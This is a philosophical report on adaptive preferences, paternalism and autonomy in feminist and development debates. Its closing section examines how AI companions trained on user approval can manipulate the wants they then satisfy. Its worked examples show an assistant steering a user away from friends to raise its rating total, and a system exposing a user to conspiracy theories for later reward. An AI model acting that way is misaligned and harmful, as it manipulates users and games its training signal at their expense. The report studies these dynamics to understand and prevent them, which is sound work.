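# Adaptive preferences, paternalism and AI manipulation: can a user's wants be questioned without disrespect?

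## Adaptive preferences, paternalism and the problem AI adds

An adaptive preference is a preference formed or changed in response to a limited set of options. Several authors also require that the limits be unjust or that the preference harm the person who holds it. The idea took shape in debates about welfare in philosophy and economics. It matters most in feminist theory and development work, where people must decide how much weight to give the stated wishes of those living in poverty or under oppression. Discounting these wishes can be disrespectful, but accepting them can mean accepting the deprivation that shaped them. AI companions raise this difficulty in a new setting, because an AI system can help produce the want it then satisfies.

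### From the fox to the undernourished woman

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the problem its best-known form in "Sour grapes" (1982), a chapter named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster's target was utilitarianism, here the view that social choices should satisfy people's wants as fully as possible. On this view, keeping the grapes from the fox is no loss, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he would never have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them out of his reach. Richard Holton, in the preface to Elster's book *Sour Grapes*, divides the complaint into two. The first is that if preferences adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, so the theory gives no guidance. The second is that the fox would have been better off with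 the grapes.

On Elster's account, the person is unaware that their preference is changing. Wanting what one cannot have is hard to bear, and a psychological drive relieves the tension by lowering the value the person places on it. Elster contrasts this with "character planning", in which someone notices their own frustration, understands its cause and deliberately cultivates wants that they can satisfy. Character planning may raise welfare without reducing autonomy, or self-government. The two processes can produce very similar wants, and in general only a want's history shows which process produced it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the difference matters but thinks Elster never draws it properly. Being unconscious cannot be enough to set adaptation apart, since hunger and sleepiness also arise without any conscious decision and nobody thinks they threaten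 autonomy. Colburn proposes that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that the preference has an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware.

Elster's longest example concerns the Industrial Revolution. Suppose a society moves from a pre-industrial state x to an industrial state y, and a still richer state z is possible. Before the change, people have preferences u, which rank x highest. Afterwards they have preferences v, which rank z above y and y above x. Suppose also that total satisfaction in x, measured by u, is greater than total satisfaction in y, measured by v, because people in y now long for z. A utilitarian who works only with rankings can recommend nothing, since people prefer x under u and y under v. One who adds up satisfaction has to recommend x, even though people in y prefer y to x. Elster finds this unacceptable, because people in y have escaped from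 wants shaped by their narrow circumstances, and a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss in satisfaction. He concedes that some of the frustration in y might come from inflated expectations, which a utilitarian could set aside as irrational, and he leaves readers to decide how much that matters to his argument.

A woman might eat too little so that her husband can overeat, and say that she is content with her share. She loses more than the fox, who misses only a meal of fruit. This example is hypothetical, but Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes real women in similar positions. Outside Mahabubnagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women who had not considered themselves malnourished before a government programme reached them. Another woman, Jayamma, saw nothing wrong with supporting her children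 through her own labour and doing all the housework while her husband spent his earnings on himself.

### Why Sen and Nussbaum distrust satisfaction

The economist Amartya Sen concluded from cases of this kind that people's sense of what is feasible affects what they "dare to desire", a phrase that Ingrid Robeyns quotes in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. In his view, someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter may still score well on happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen's best-known evidence is a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Nussbaum reports that 45.6% of widowers ranked their own health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, and that no widow chose "indifferent". Yet widows tended to be especially deprived in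 health and nutrition.

The survey does not quite prove that the widows' wants had adapted, because it records what they told an official body. Nussbaum observes in the same chapter that women under oppression often speak differently to people they trust, so some of the widows may have been cautious rather than content. Sen's conclusion about measurement holds either way, because their answers were a bad guide to their health.

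Nussbaum's fieldwork supports the same conclusion. After the government programme, the women near Mahabubnagar washed more often, protected their food from flies and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also became far more discontented. Judged by satisfaction alone, the programme might have looked like a failure, but the women would not have chosen to return to their earlier lives.

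Sen and Nussbaum therefore judge how well people live by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. On this view, a lack of food is bad for the undernourished woman whether or not she minds it. Nussbaum rejects both the view that every existing preference deserves equal weight in politics and the view that what people want is irrelevant to what is good for them. She thinks it has some importance that a person reaches out for something, because people are active, striving beings. Her list of central capabilities also sets out opportunities that a government should secure but that citizens may decline to use.

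Nussbaum disagrees with Elster about which adjustments are a cause for concern. A child who wants to fly like a bird eventually drops the idea, and is probably better off for it. That change has the same structure as the fable, yet nobody should try to reverse it. Nussbaum argues that Jayamma's case is different because Jayamma has given up something people have a right to expect, and saying so requires an account of justice and of central human goods. Unlike Elster's cases, Sen's also include people who never wanted the missing good because they had lived without it all their lives.

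Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, points out a weakness in this repair, which is that Nussbaum never defines an adaptive preference and relies on persuasive examples. Without a principled definition, a theorist may wrongly discount someone's preference and, with it, that person's standing as a moral agent. It is also unclear how common adaptive preferences are. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, in which past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. She also cites David Clark's judgement that the evidence from development studies gives the adaptation argument only limited support.

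### Three explanations for one small meal

The woman's behaviour does not reveal why she eats so little, and the possible explanations call for different responses.

She may be choosing the best of bad options, and her wants may not have changed at all. Perhaps her husband becomes violent when his plate is half empty, or perhaps he does heavy work and the family depends on his wage. In either case, she would take more food if doing so didn't risk these harms. A review of Serene Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes as familiar the point that choices show how a person ranks the available options, but not how they would rank others. The thesis *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who cannot feed her daughter and sees marriage to a financially stable man as the girl's only means of survival. The prevailing view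 counts such forced trade-offs as adaptive preferences, but the thesis argues that they should not count. If bad options fully explain a choice, the obvious remedy is to provide better ones.

Or she may want to be healthy as much as anyone but eat too little because she falsely believes that women need much less food than they do. Information might then be enough to change her behaviour. Elster illustrates the difference between a mistaken belief and a changed preference with a man who misses a promotion. The man has misread the situation if he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, but his preference has changed if he decides that the top job was not worth having. Course notes on Sen and Nussbaum from Pomona College warn against assuming that the women in the food example were mistaken, since they may have known what they needed and had other priorities.

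Finally, she may have come to prefer what is available. She knows what a healthy diet is but no longer wants one, or never did, because she has always thought large portions were for men. A nutrition leaflet or more food in the house may not change that, at least not quickly. Only this explanation involves an adaptive preference in Elster's or Sen's sense. Real cases will often mix all three. The women near Mahabubnagar, for example, lacked clean water, did not know that they were malnourished and felt no anger about either.

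### Paternalism and autonomy

How far anyone may go in response is a question about paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's entry "Paternalism" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* sets three conditions for it: an act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and whoever interferes does so only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. Explaining nutrition to the undernourished woman would not normally interfere with her liberty or autonomy, but compelling her to eat an equal share would.

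Dworkin also distinguishes soft from hard paternalism, and weak from strong. A soft paternalist would stop a man from stepping onto a damaged bridge only to find out whether he knows about the damage, while a hard paternalist would sometimes hold him back even if he does. A weak paternalist interferes only when people choose means likely to defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist also interferes when the ends themselves seem mistaken. So if the woman wants to be healthy and misjudges what that takes, a weak paternalist has grounds to step in, but only a strong paternalist does if she has stopped caring about her health.

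Much then depends on whether her choice is autonomous, and philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires. Natalie Stoljar surveys the main positions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*.

Procedural accounts look at how a person relates to their own motives. A preference is autonomous if its holder has reflected on it critically, or could do so, and has revised or kept it in light of that reflection. The content of the preference does not matter, so a woman who has thought hard about giving up her food and stands by it may meet this standard.

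Substantive accounts of autonomy build in values. Strong versions limit what a person can autonomously want, and they don't count a preference for subservience as autonomous, however much thought the person has given it. Weak versions set no such limit but require the person to have certain attitudes, such as self-respect or a firm sense of their own worth.

Relational accounts start from the fact that people develop and exercise autonomy among other people. In causal versions, relationships and social conditions can foster or stunt autonomy. In constitutive versions, those conditions are part of what autonomy is, so someone in slavery lacks it whatever they think about their situation. A relational theorist can also hold a procedural or a substantive view, so the labels overlap.

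### Two users and one stated preference

The following two users are invented and serve as test cases throughout this report. Both prefer to spend their evenings with an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Both say so and add that they do not want to be questioned about it.

The first user had friends nearby. The company behind the app trained it to bring users back, and the user's preference for it grew with use. That preference is an AI-cultivated want, one that an AI system's behaviour helped to produce or strengthen, whether or not anyone intended it. The second user is housebound and has few visitors. This user's app was not trained to bring users back, and the preference for it is a reasoned response to the options available in the evening.

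Elster's main practical check for adaptation is that if a person wants to do something, and knows they are free to do it and free not to, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. Awkwardly, the first user passes easily, with friends a short walk away, while the second attracts suspicion for having few alternatives, although this may be a case of character planning or simply of making the best of a bad situation. Elster designed the check for scarcity, and he acknowledges that a want that passes may still have another disreputable origin, such as manipulation. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of engaging it, though authors differ on whether it must be hidden or intended. Elster separates it from adaptation because it comes from outside the person, and he condemns it without much discussion. He also doubted that rulers could make their subjects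 content by deliberately trying to. But an app can have this effect without anyone planning it, since training can strengthen whatever behaviour keeps people coming back.

Holton's point about limitless adaptation then becomes a practical matter. A company whose product can shape what users want can satisfy them either by serving the wants they came with or by fostering wants that the product already meets. Users may report the same satisfaction in both cases.

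An observer could respond to the two users with a diagnosis, the judgment that a preference is adaptive or manipulated and so deserves less weight. A diagnosis is not yet paternalism on Dworkin's definition, because it interferes with nothing, but critics hold that it can belittle a person's judgment and lead to interference. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, sees deep problems in treating adaptive preferences as non-autonomous. The alternative is deference, which means acting on what the users now say they want without asking how the want arose. Deference can become certifying the want, which goes further than leaving the user free to act on it, because it treats the want as the user's own and as good evidence of what benefits them.

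Discounting what the two users say, on the suspicion that their wants are adaptive or manipulated, risks belittling two adults, at least one of whom has judged the situation soundly. But anyone who takes both at their word and counts their satisfaction as proof of benefit may be endorsing a want that the app helped to produce.

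## Why feminist critics object to discounting what people say they want

Most of the critics discussed here are feminists who want to end the conditions that produce adaptive preferences. But they object to the common explanation that people put up with those conditions because something is wrong with their preferences. If that explains why a woman accepts a bad arrangement, her account of her own life loses authority and someone else must say what she would want if she were free. The critics object that people who comply with unjust norms can still exercise agency, that autonomy protects people from interference, that people know their own situation, and that ignorant help can do harm.

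### Bargaining under constraint

In 2002, the philosopher Uma Narayan criticised two stock images of women who follow patriarchal customs such as veiling: the "prisoner" of patriarchy, who veils because someone forces her to, and the "dupe", who has absorbed the custom so thoroughly that she sees no reason to question it. Narayan thought that many women are neither. They comply partly because they have practical and emotional stakes in the approval of family elders and in their standing in the community. She called this "bargaining with patriarchy", a phrase from Kandiyoti.

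Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, retells Narayan's example of women who veil partly because they live on the income from a shrine, whose appeal to visitors depends on their visible purity. Closing the shrine would remove a reason to veil, but it would also leave the women poorer.

Narayan calls the opposing picture "the engulfing view". *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* (Daventry, 2020) quotes her complaint that it portrays women as "capable only of zombielike acquiescence to patriarchal norms" and reduces their desires to symptoms of their subjection. The legal scholar Leti Volpp makes a related complaint in *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, where she argues that the history of colonialism partly explains the belief that minority cultures subordinate women more than Western culture does. In her view, treating minority women as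 victims of their cultures hides both their agency and the other forces that affect their lives. Someone who accepts "culture" as the explanation may overlook the effects of wages or the law.

The bargaining argument shows that a woman has made a choice, but not that the terms were fair. Narayan aimed it mainly at state policy. Supporters of coercive measures against veiling often argue that women in poor countries have so few options that their choices deserve less respect. Narayan found the motives and effects of past state campaigns against the veil deeply troubling.

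### Autonomy as a shield

Khader's own argument in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* starts from what people use the idea of autonomy for. A doctor defers to a patient's decision about treatment, and citizens do not force one another to vote a particular way, because these decisions belong to the person who makes them. So, Khader points out, calling a choice non-autonomous means making a moral judgment about whether it deserves respect.

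Her main target is the constitutive kind of relational theory, which holds that decent social conditions are part of what autonomy is. She illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Marina Oshana. Two women come to embrace life as submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but only one lives in a society that offers no way out. Constitutive theorists can call that woman less autonomous, although nothing in her mind is different. Natalie Stoljar has proposed a similar standard, which requires autonomous people to be able to defy oppressive norms without loss. By such standards, oppressed people are less autonomous by definition, however they reached their decisions.

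Khader thinks this has perverse results. If autonomy entitles people to run their own lives, those who are dominated end up with a weaker entitlement than those who dominate them. The usual argument against coercing them, that coercion violates autonomy, also no longer applies. And if having good options is part of being autonomous, forcing new options on a woman can count as making her more autonomous.

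These theories also make some losses hard to see. Khader imagines Lydia, an attorney and a woman of colour who straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and presses her interests indirectly so that colleagues and clients see her as competent rather than hostile. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy doing these things. A reform that ended these practices might widen women's options in the long run, but it would take away something she cares about. A theorist who counts new options and self-government as parts of a single good can treat the gain as making up for the loss, regardless of what Lydia says.

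Defenders of relational theories have several replies. Stoljar says that women need only the "freedom to do otherwise", so nobody has to force them to use it. Khader answers that coercion is sometimes the best way to secure an option. Compulsory vaccination secures the option of not having rubella, and Clare Chambers has supported a ban on breast implants on similar grounds, arguing that it could free women from the expectation that they have large breasts. Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into self-governance, self-authorization and self-determination, and places opportunities under self-determination. Khader replies that this division protects nobody unless self-governance outweighs the other two, in which case self-governance looks like the true core of autonomy. Oshana accepts part of the charge and says that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed to preserve a person's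 autonomy. Humphries (2025) defends accounts like Oshana's in *Defending Relational Autonomy*.

Khader's argument is strongest against constitutive theories, because a constitutive theorist can judge Lydia from her circumstances alone. Procedural theorists, who look at how a person has reflected, may also find that many oppressed people fall short, because nobody encouraged them to develop the necessary skills. But Khader notes that such a finding would be contingent and empirical. A procedural theorist would have to learn something about Lydia herself before judging her.

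### What outsiders miss

People who seem mistaken about their own interests are often right about what a proposed change would do to them. Khader argues that outsiders find these effects hard to detect because oppression creates complicated choices, and the people who face those choices understand the stakes best. Oppressed people may also lack words for their experience, have reason to fear speaking up, or meet listeners who think they are stupid. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this "epistemic oppression". A theory that ranks oppressed people as less autonomous gives such listeners another reason not to believe them.

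Khader's 2011 book describes three mistakes that outsiders make when they diagnose adaptive preferences. Ann Cudd sets them out in her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

The first is "psychologizing the structural", treating a choice as a sign of what someone wants overall when she may only be making the best of a bad situation. An observer who attributed the housebound user's evenings on the app to a craving for it would make this mistake.

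"Misidentifying imposed trade-offs" comes from treating a good life as one quantity, when it consists of separate goods that can conflict. Khader's example is a woman who risks exposure to HIV because she does not want to anger her husband. She accepts that danger to keep her income and her physical safety, but an outsider might conclude that she prefers unprotected sex or cannot stand up for herself. Cudd finds the example odd because a single measure could explain the choice just as well. On her reading, the woman prefers a risk of dying later from HIV to a risk of dying sooner from assault or starvation. On both readings, the outsider overlooks the dangers that the woman weighed against HIV.

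The third mistake, "confusing difference with deprivation", is failing to recognise an unfamiliar way of life as a good one.

In her essay, Khader cites Patricia Hill Collins, Maria Lugones and Narayan for the view that oppression makes people especially alert to how the social world works. She is more cautious in her journal article, where she points out that seeing what is wrong with society is not the same as being able to think and act for oneself. An insider has an advantage in knowing facts about her situation, such as what she would lose by leaving her husband. It is less clear that she has the same advantage in knowing what caused her own wants. She may be able to predict exactly how her in-laws would react if she left and still have no special insight into why she stopped wanting to leave.

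### The girl who leaves school to marry

The practical argument is that badly informed help makes people's lives worse. According to Khader, development projects that ignored women's wishes have increased their workloads and made them more vulnerable to poverty and violence. Projects against early marriage have tried to raise girls' educational aspirations while ignoring girls who said the problem was a lack of economic opportunity. Some programmes have refused small loans to girls who had left school, penalising the people they were meant to help.

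Her central example is a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose. Girls in her area who finish school cannot find decent jobs, and marriage offers some economic security. She may dream of a career, and of a world in which finishing school is worth the money. But she cannot create that world on her own or in time, so she decides that she would lose too much by refusing the match.

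Suppose an official concludes that a girl's decision to leave school and marry is not autonomous because her options are so poor. Khader expects three errors to follow. The official has little reason to ask why she is leaving school, and so may never learn whether the cause is violence in the classroom, controlling parents or a lack of jobs. An official who equates autonomy with opportunity may also think that preventing the marriage makes the girl more able to do what she wants, even though she has said she wants to marry. And the official may overlook how useful a bad option can be to someone who has no good ones.

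Khader therefore suggests that removing the option to marry may make sense only if something replaces it that is "both realistic and recognized as such by the girl". Keeping her in a school that leads to no job is not a realistic replacement. A new training scheme might lead to real jobs, but she may not recognize it as realistic if she has watched earlier schemes collapse and doubts that this one will last. To meet Khader's condition, the official has to find out about such doubts and answer them.

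Khader's condition for removing an option also creates a difficulty, which she illustrates with a girl who judges correctly that marriage is her best economic prospect but has also come to believe that women should not earn an income. The girl might not recognise any job as a real alternative, so a belief rooted in her oppression could keep the marriage option in place indefinitely. Khader agrees that something is wrong with the belief, but she sees no more reason to doubt this girl's autonomy than that of a boy who has learned that men must earn, since both absorbed what the people around them taught. The condition restricts only the removal of an option, so reformers can still create jobs and try to change the girl's mind.

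Khader opposes early marriage and thinks feminists should try to end the practice of girls leaving school early. In her view, they can respect the girl's judgment without accepting the status quo. Her examples show how interventions can fail, but not how often. They are a good reason to investigate before acting, and to be most cautious when a mistake would be hard to undo, as it would be if officials forced a girl to stay in a violent school.

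### Baber's defence of preference satisfaction

Harriet Baber accepts much of this criticism but disagrees with Khader's view that adaptive preferences make it wrong for development policy to aim at satisfying preferences. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) replies that true adaptive preferences are rare, and that most well-known examples involve women who wanted something better all along.

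Baber's case depends on separating preference from desire. A desire, in the sense she thinks Nussbaum has in mind, is a felt craving that causes frustration if unmet. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. Someone can therefore prefer a thing without craving it. Baber says she no longer yearns for bread and cheese, for example, but would choose them over vegetables and tofu if they did not make her gain weight.

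Baber applies this to Jayamma, who in Nussbaum's account hauled bricks at a kiln for less than the men earned and did not protest. Baber thinks Jayamma would have ranked a better job first, her existing job without resentment second, and the same job with resentment last. No better job was available, so she settled for her second choice. Nussbaum also describes Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband. On Baber's reading, Vasanti most wanted a home without beatings but preferred a home with occasional beatings to no home. She believed, with good reason, that staying was her only way to have a home. When her family unexpectedly took her back, she left.

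For contrast, Baber describes the hostages in the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, some of whom grew attached to their captors and rejected the authorities' help. One hostage asked the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Baber accepts that the hostages' preferences had changed, because they did not take the chance to escape. The women in Nussbaum's accounts took better options once they believed those options were available.

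This explains why Vasanti stayed, but it leaves out part of what Nussbaum found. Nussbaum says in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* that Vasanti seems to have thought of abuse as painful and bad, but also as something women have to put up with. She lacked the idea that it violated her rights. A person can rank her options sensibly and still not see that she has been wronged. Baber dismisses a similar claim about Jayamma as speculation, but she also speculates, for instance about what the women near Mahabubnagar would have said if asked about clean water before the government programme began.

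Baber also has to explain surveys in which women say that wife-beating can be justified. In the figures she cites, a third or more of women in 19 countries agreed that it can, including 96% in Rwanda. She suggests that many of them were reporting their community's rules and not their own values. As evidence, she notes that agreement has fallen in places such as Nigeria, from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. She also cites research in seven African countries, where secondary or higher education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice. In her view, education and access to media teach women that people elsewhere live differently. But the figures would look much the same if women's values had changed, so they do not show which explanation is right.

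Anyone who uses Baber's argument to defend taking people at their word faces a larger problem. Baber gives weight to what someone would choose if fully informed, and she says plainly that people can be wrong about their own preferences. An observer who attributes to the silent Jayamma a preference for a better job still goes beyond what Jayamma says, even if this is more flattering than calling her preferences deformed. Baber also assumes that most people want better conditions. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* questions a similar assumption in the adaptive-preference literature, namely that people naturally move away from subordination and towards flourishing unless something imposed on them disrupts this.

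### How the public judges a woman who stays

Philosophers' intuitions about such cases differ sharply. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty, Eskins and colleagues (2024) studied what the public thinks. They gave people a short story about a woman who endures domestic violence, varied its cultural setting, and asked about her attitudes, what she should do and who was to blame. People often thought the woman had adapted to her situation, yet tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and true to her identity. Respondents' gender and political orientation affected their answers, but the cultural setting did not.

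Khader and Volpp both say that Westerners are quick to assume that women in other cultures have not thought for themselves, so they might have expected a different result. This study found no sign of such a double standard, but it used only one kind of case, and opinions about a story may not match how an official treats a real applicant. In *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy*, their introduction to the book that contains the study, Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024) note that the limits of such stories and surveys have led researchers to look for other methods.

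Chakrabarty and colleagues also found some tendency to blame the victim, which complicates the case for calling people autonomous out of respect. This does not prove that the people who thought the woman free were the ones who blamed her. But seeing a choice as free can make the chooser seem responsible for what follows, so people who see the woman as free will not necessarily treat her with sympathy.

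### Whether the diagnosis is itself disrespectful

Cudd agrees with Khader that outsiders often misread people's choices, but she rejects the conclusion that adaptive preferences are compatible with autonomy. In her review she objects that Khader "derives a metaphysical conclusion from moral or pragmatic premises". In Cudd's summary, Khader argues that it would be wrong or ineffective to tell people to abandon their cultures, and infers that their preferences must be autonomous. Cudd concedes that this oversimplifies, but she identifies a real gap in the argument. A man can be a poor judge of character even if it would be unkind to tell him so and foolish to base a policy on it.

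Khader's later article suggests an answer. "Autonomy" is a technical term in philosophy, feminists disagree about which cases it covers, and intuition alone will not settle the disagreement. Khader argues that when several definitions are reasonable, people have some choice about which to adopt and should consider the consequences of adopting it. This is a good reply if the question is which definition should govern policy. But a definition chosen for the protection it gives is not evidence that a particular woman is in fact directing her own life.

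Daventry goes further than Cudd and denies that withholding the label "autonomous" is disrespectful in itself. The test case is the philosopher Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife", who buys the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job and gives little weight to her own friendships. She believes serving her family is a woman's proper role, and she is proud of doing it well. Some theorists think the norms that motivate her keep her from being autonomous. Others, such as Marilyn Friedman, worry that demanding theories of autonomy lead people to see more of the others around them as "failures at personhood".

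Daventry asks what the disrespect consists of. It cannot simply be that the theory denies autonomy to people who have it, because whether they have it is in dispute. One worry is that the label justifies interference. Daventry replies that having the authority to govern one's own life is different from actually governing it, and that this authority may require only the capacity for self-government. One can therefore doubt that the Deferential Wife is fully self-governing and still insist that nobody may overrule her. Narayan's worry is that the label hides women's skill in handling hard choices. Daventry replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so a theorist can acknowledge the skill and still think the women's autonomy is incomplete. Daventry adds that it can be patronising to pretend out of niceness that an oppressed woman has all the self-direction she could want.

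Begon similarly argues that critics confuse two uses of the term "adaptive preferences" when they think it casts doubt on people's rationality. Sen, for example, could distrust the Calcutta widows' answers without calling the widows irrational.

Khader objects to theorists who split autonomy into two levels, and asks what they gain by calling social conditions "autonomy" when they could call them opportunities. This objection has little force against Daventry's theory, which makes autonomy depend on self-respect and not on outside conditions. Khader's practical worry is harder to answer. People are used to thinking of autonomy as a mental capacity, so "she lacks options" easily turns into "she cannot judge for herself". Khader quotes the editors of a 2018 collection, who report that some readers of relational theories infer that women's "bad" choices need not be respected. Daventry has shown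 that a careful theorist can avoid this inference, but the people who run programmes may not be so careful. Daventry also accepts that telling someone to her face that she lacks autonomy would probably be disrespectful, even if the general claim is not.

### What the critics recommend

None of these critics asks for unconditional deference. Narayan wants state policies to take into account that women who comply with patriarchal customs are making choices within constraints. Khader defends a presumption against hard paternalism, which places heavy burdens on what a person has chosen. This presumption can be overridden, and she says that the losses of people who have internalised their oppression are not a decisive reason against social change. She wants reformers to notice those losses and prefer strategies that keep them small.

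The critics also disagree about how to help. Baber calls the diagnosis of adaptive preference "patronizing and insulting" and dismisses discussion groups run by culturally sensitive aid workers. She says poor women need money, along with decent roads, reliable electricity and adequate policing. Khader doubts that money is enough, since a woman who earns more may face more violence at home. Cudd sees this as a reason to both raise women's incomes and reduce the violence.

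Khader herself proposes that public institutions should intervene, working out the aims and methods with the people concerned. She argues that this answers the charge of paternalism as long as those people want to flourish. She admits that some do not, and regards them as the difficult cases for her theory.

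## How AI systems can produce the wants they then satisfy

AI companies redesign their products to earn users' approval, and the products can influence what users approve of. A want that an app helped to produce can then count as evidence that the app is doing well, and as a reason to train it to behave that way more often. The women in Khader's and Baber's examples adjusted to poverty, custom or a violent husband, but nobody was redesigning those conditions to earn their approval.

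### The feedback loop

The loop begins when an AI system does something that shifts what the user wants. The user then rates the system highly or returns to it, and training reinforces whatever led to the rating or the visit.

The first of the two invented users, who has friends nearby, tells the companion app one evening about a dull weekend. The app could suggest calling a friend, or it could send a warm reply and a question that keeps the conversation going. One warm reply probably changes little, but after several weeks of them, the user may look forward to the app more and to friends less. The user gives a thumbs-up or opens the app again the next day, and the company records either one as a success.

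The training step is a normal part of building a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does it for ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt. The company rates them using a set of "reward signals", then updates the model to make the kinds of response that scored well more likely. Some signals concern whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and another concerns whether users like it.

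When users rate replies by how much they like them, the ratings do not show whether a reply met a want the user already had or one that earlier replies had fostered. Training therefore strengthens the behaviour that earned the rating in both cases. People who never rated anything also use the next version of the model, so the approval of some users helps determine how it influences others.

### Ten evenings with an assistant

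Suppose a company scores an assistant on the total of one user's ratings over ten weeks. Each week the assistant suggests a way to spend an evening, and the user follows the suggestion and rates the evening out of ten. At the start, the user rates an evening with friends 8 and an evening chatting with the assistant 5.

If the assistant suggests friends every week, it scores 10 × 8 = 80. If it suggests chat every week, it scores only 5 in each of the first two weeks, but after that the user rates chat 9 and friends 3. The remaining eight weeks add 8 × 9 = 72, for a total of 82. Training that maximises the total will favour the plan that changes the user.

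The company could instead have applied one set of ratings to all ten weeks, either the user's original ratings or the final ones.

| Ratings that count | Friends every week | Chat every week | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user gives each week | 80 | 82 | Chat |
| The user's original ratings | 80 | 50 | Friends |
| The user's changed ratings | 30 | 90 | Chat |

The user rated every evening honestly and the arithmetic in each row is correct, so the verdict depends entirely on which set of ratings is used. There is a case for each. The weekly ratings come from the person living through each evening. The original ratings were not influenced by the assistant. The changed ratings come from someone who has tried both kinds of evening, although the assistant partly shaped that person's tastes.

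The company also could not tell from the total it tracks that the user had lost interest in other people. The user's rating for an evening with friends fell from 8 to 3, but this did not lower the total, because the assistant never suggested one again. The total would still be 82 if the rating had stayed at 8.

Elster's comparison of pre-industrial and industrial society has a similar structure, but in his example nobody earned a higher score by changing people's preferences.

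The housebound user might give the same final ratings without the assistant's influence. They might rate chat at 9 and a trip across town to see friends at 3 only because the trip is exhausting. Whether the origin of the first user's want makes it less authentic is a separate question.

### Carroll and colleagues on rewards that change

The yardsticks in the example correspond to ways of scoring an AI system that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines mathematically. Researchers had already warned that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences could do better by making those preferences easier to satisfy. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, made the point in 2019. The 2024 paper formalized the problem as described here, providing a language for stating it and comparing possible solutions.

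Engineers often model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward Markov decision process adds a set of "cognitive states", written θ, which cover anything that affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. The user in the ten-week example has two cognitive states. R_θ scores friends at 8 and chat at 5 in the original state, and friends at 3 and chat at 9 in the changed one.

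The system's designer then has to specify whose ratings count at each step. Carroll and colleagues' "real-time" objective adds up the reward according to the person's state at each moment, R_θt. The "initial reward" objective uses the person's starting function, R_θ0, throughout. The "final reward" objective scores each plan with the function the person has at the end of that plan. Friends would then earn 80 rather than 30, because a user who only ever sees friends never changes, but chat would still score higher, at 90.

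Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the system loses 100 points for the first exposure. But that exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points for each further one. Under the real-time objective, which scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, the best plan is to expose him whenever the system has more than two steps.

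Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already use these objectives, at least roughly. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long period come close to the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers who learn a person's preferences once, and then train a system to satisfy them, come close to the initial objective. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare responses after reading them, which resembles the final objective because people judge each response after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots flatter.

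Serving a person's original preferences can lock them into views they would have outgrown, even though it may look like the safe choice. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that serves Charlie's initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. The same objective can also produce changes that the person comes to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would not want that life once he had it. A system that serves the original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes.

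Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find flaws in all of them. One of their own proposals allows a plan only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Suppose the user in the ten-week example would see friends every week if there were no assistant. By the original ratings, each evening of chat loses three points, so the rule allows only the plan that changes nothing.

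That seems the right result, but suppose the assistant had suggested choir practice instead of chat to someone who would otherwise have watched television. The ratings could be identical, with choir rising from 5 to 9 and television falling from 8 to 3. Many people would be grateful for the suggestion, yet the rule forbids it. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story behind a case can reverse people's intuitions while the mathematics stays the same, and conclude that the formal structure alone may not identify the right objective. As with Nussbaum's child who stops wanting to fly, someone has to judge which changes are acceptable, and people's ratings cannot decide that.

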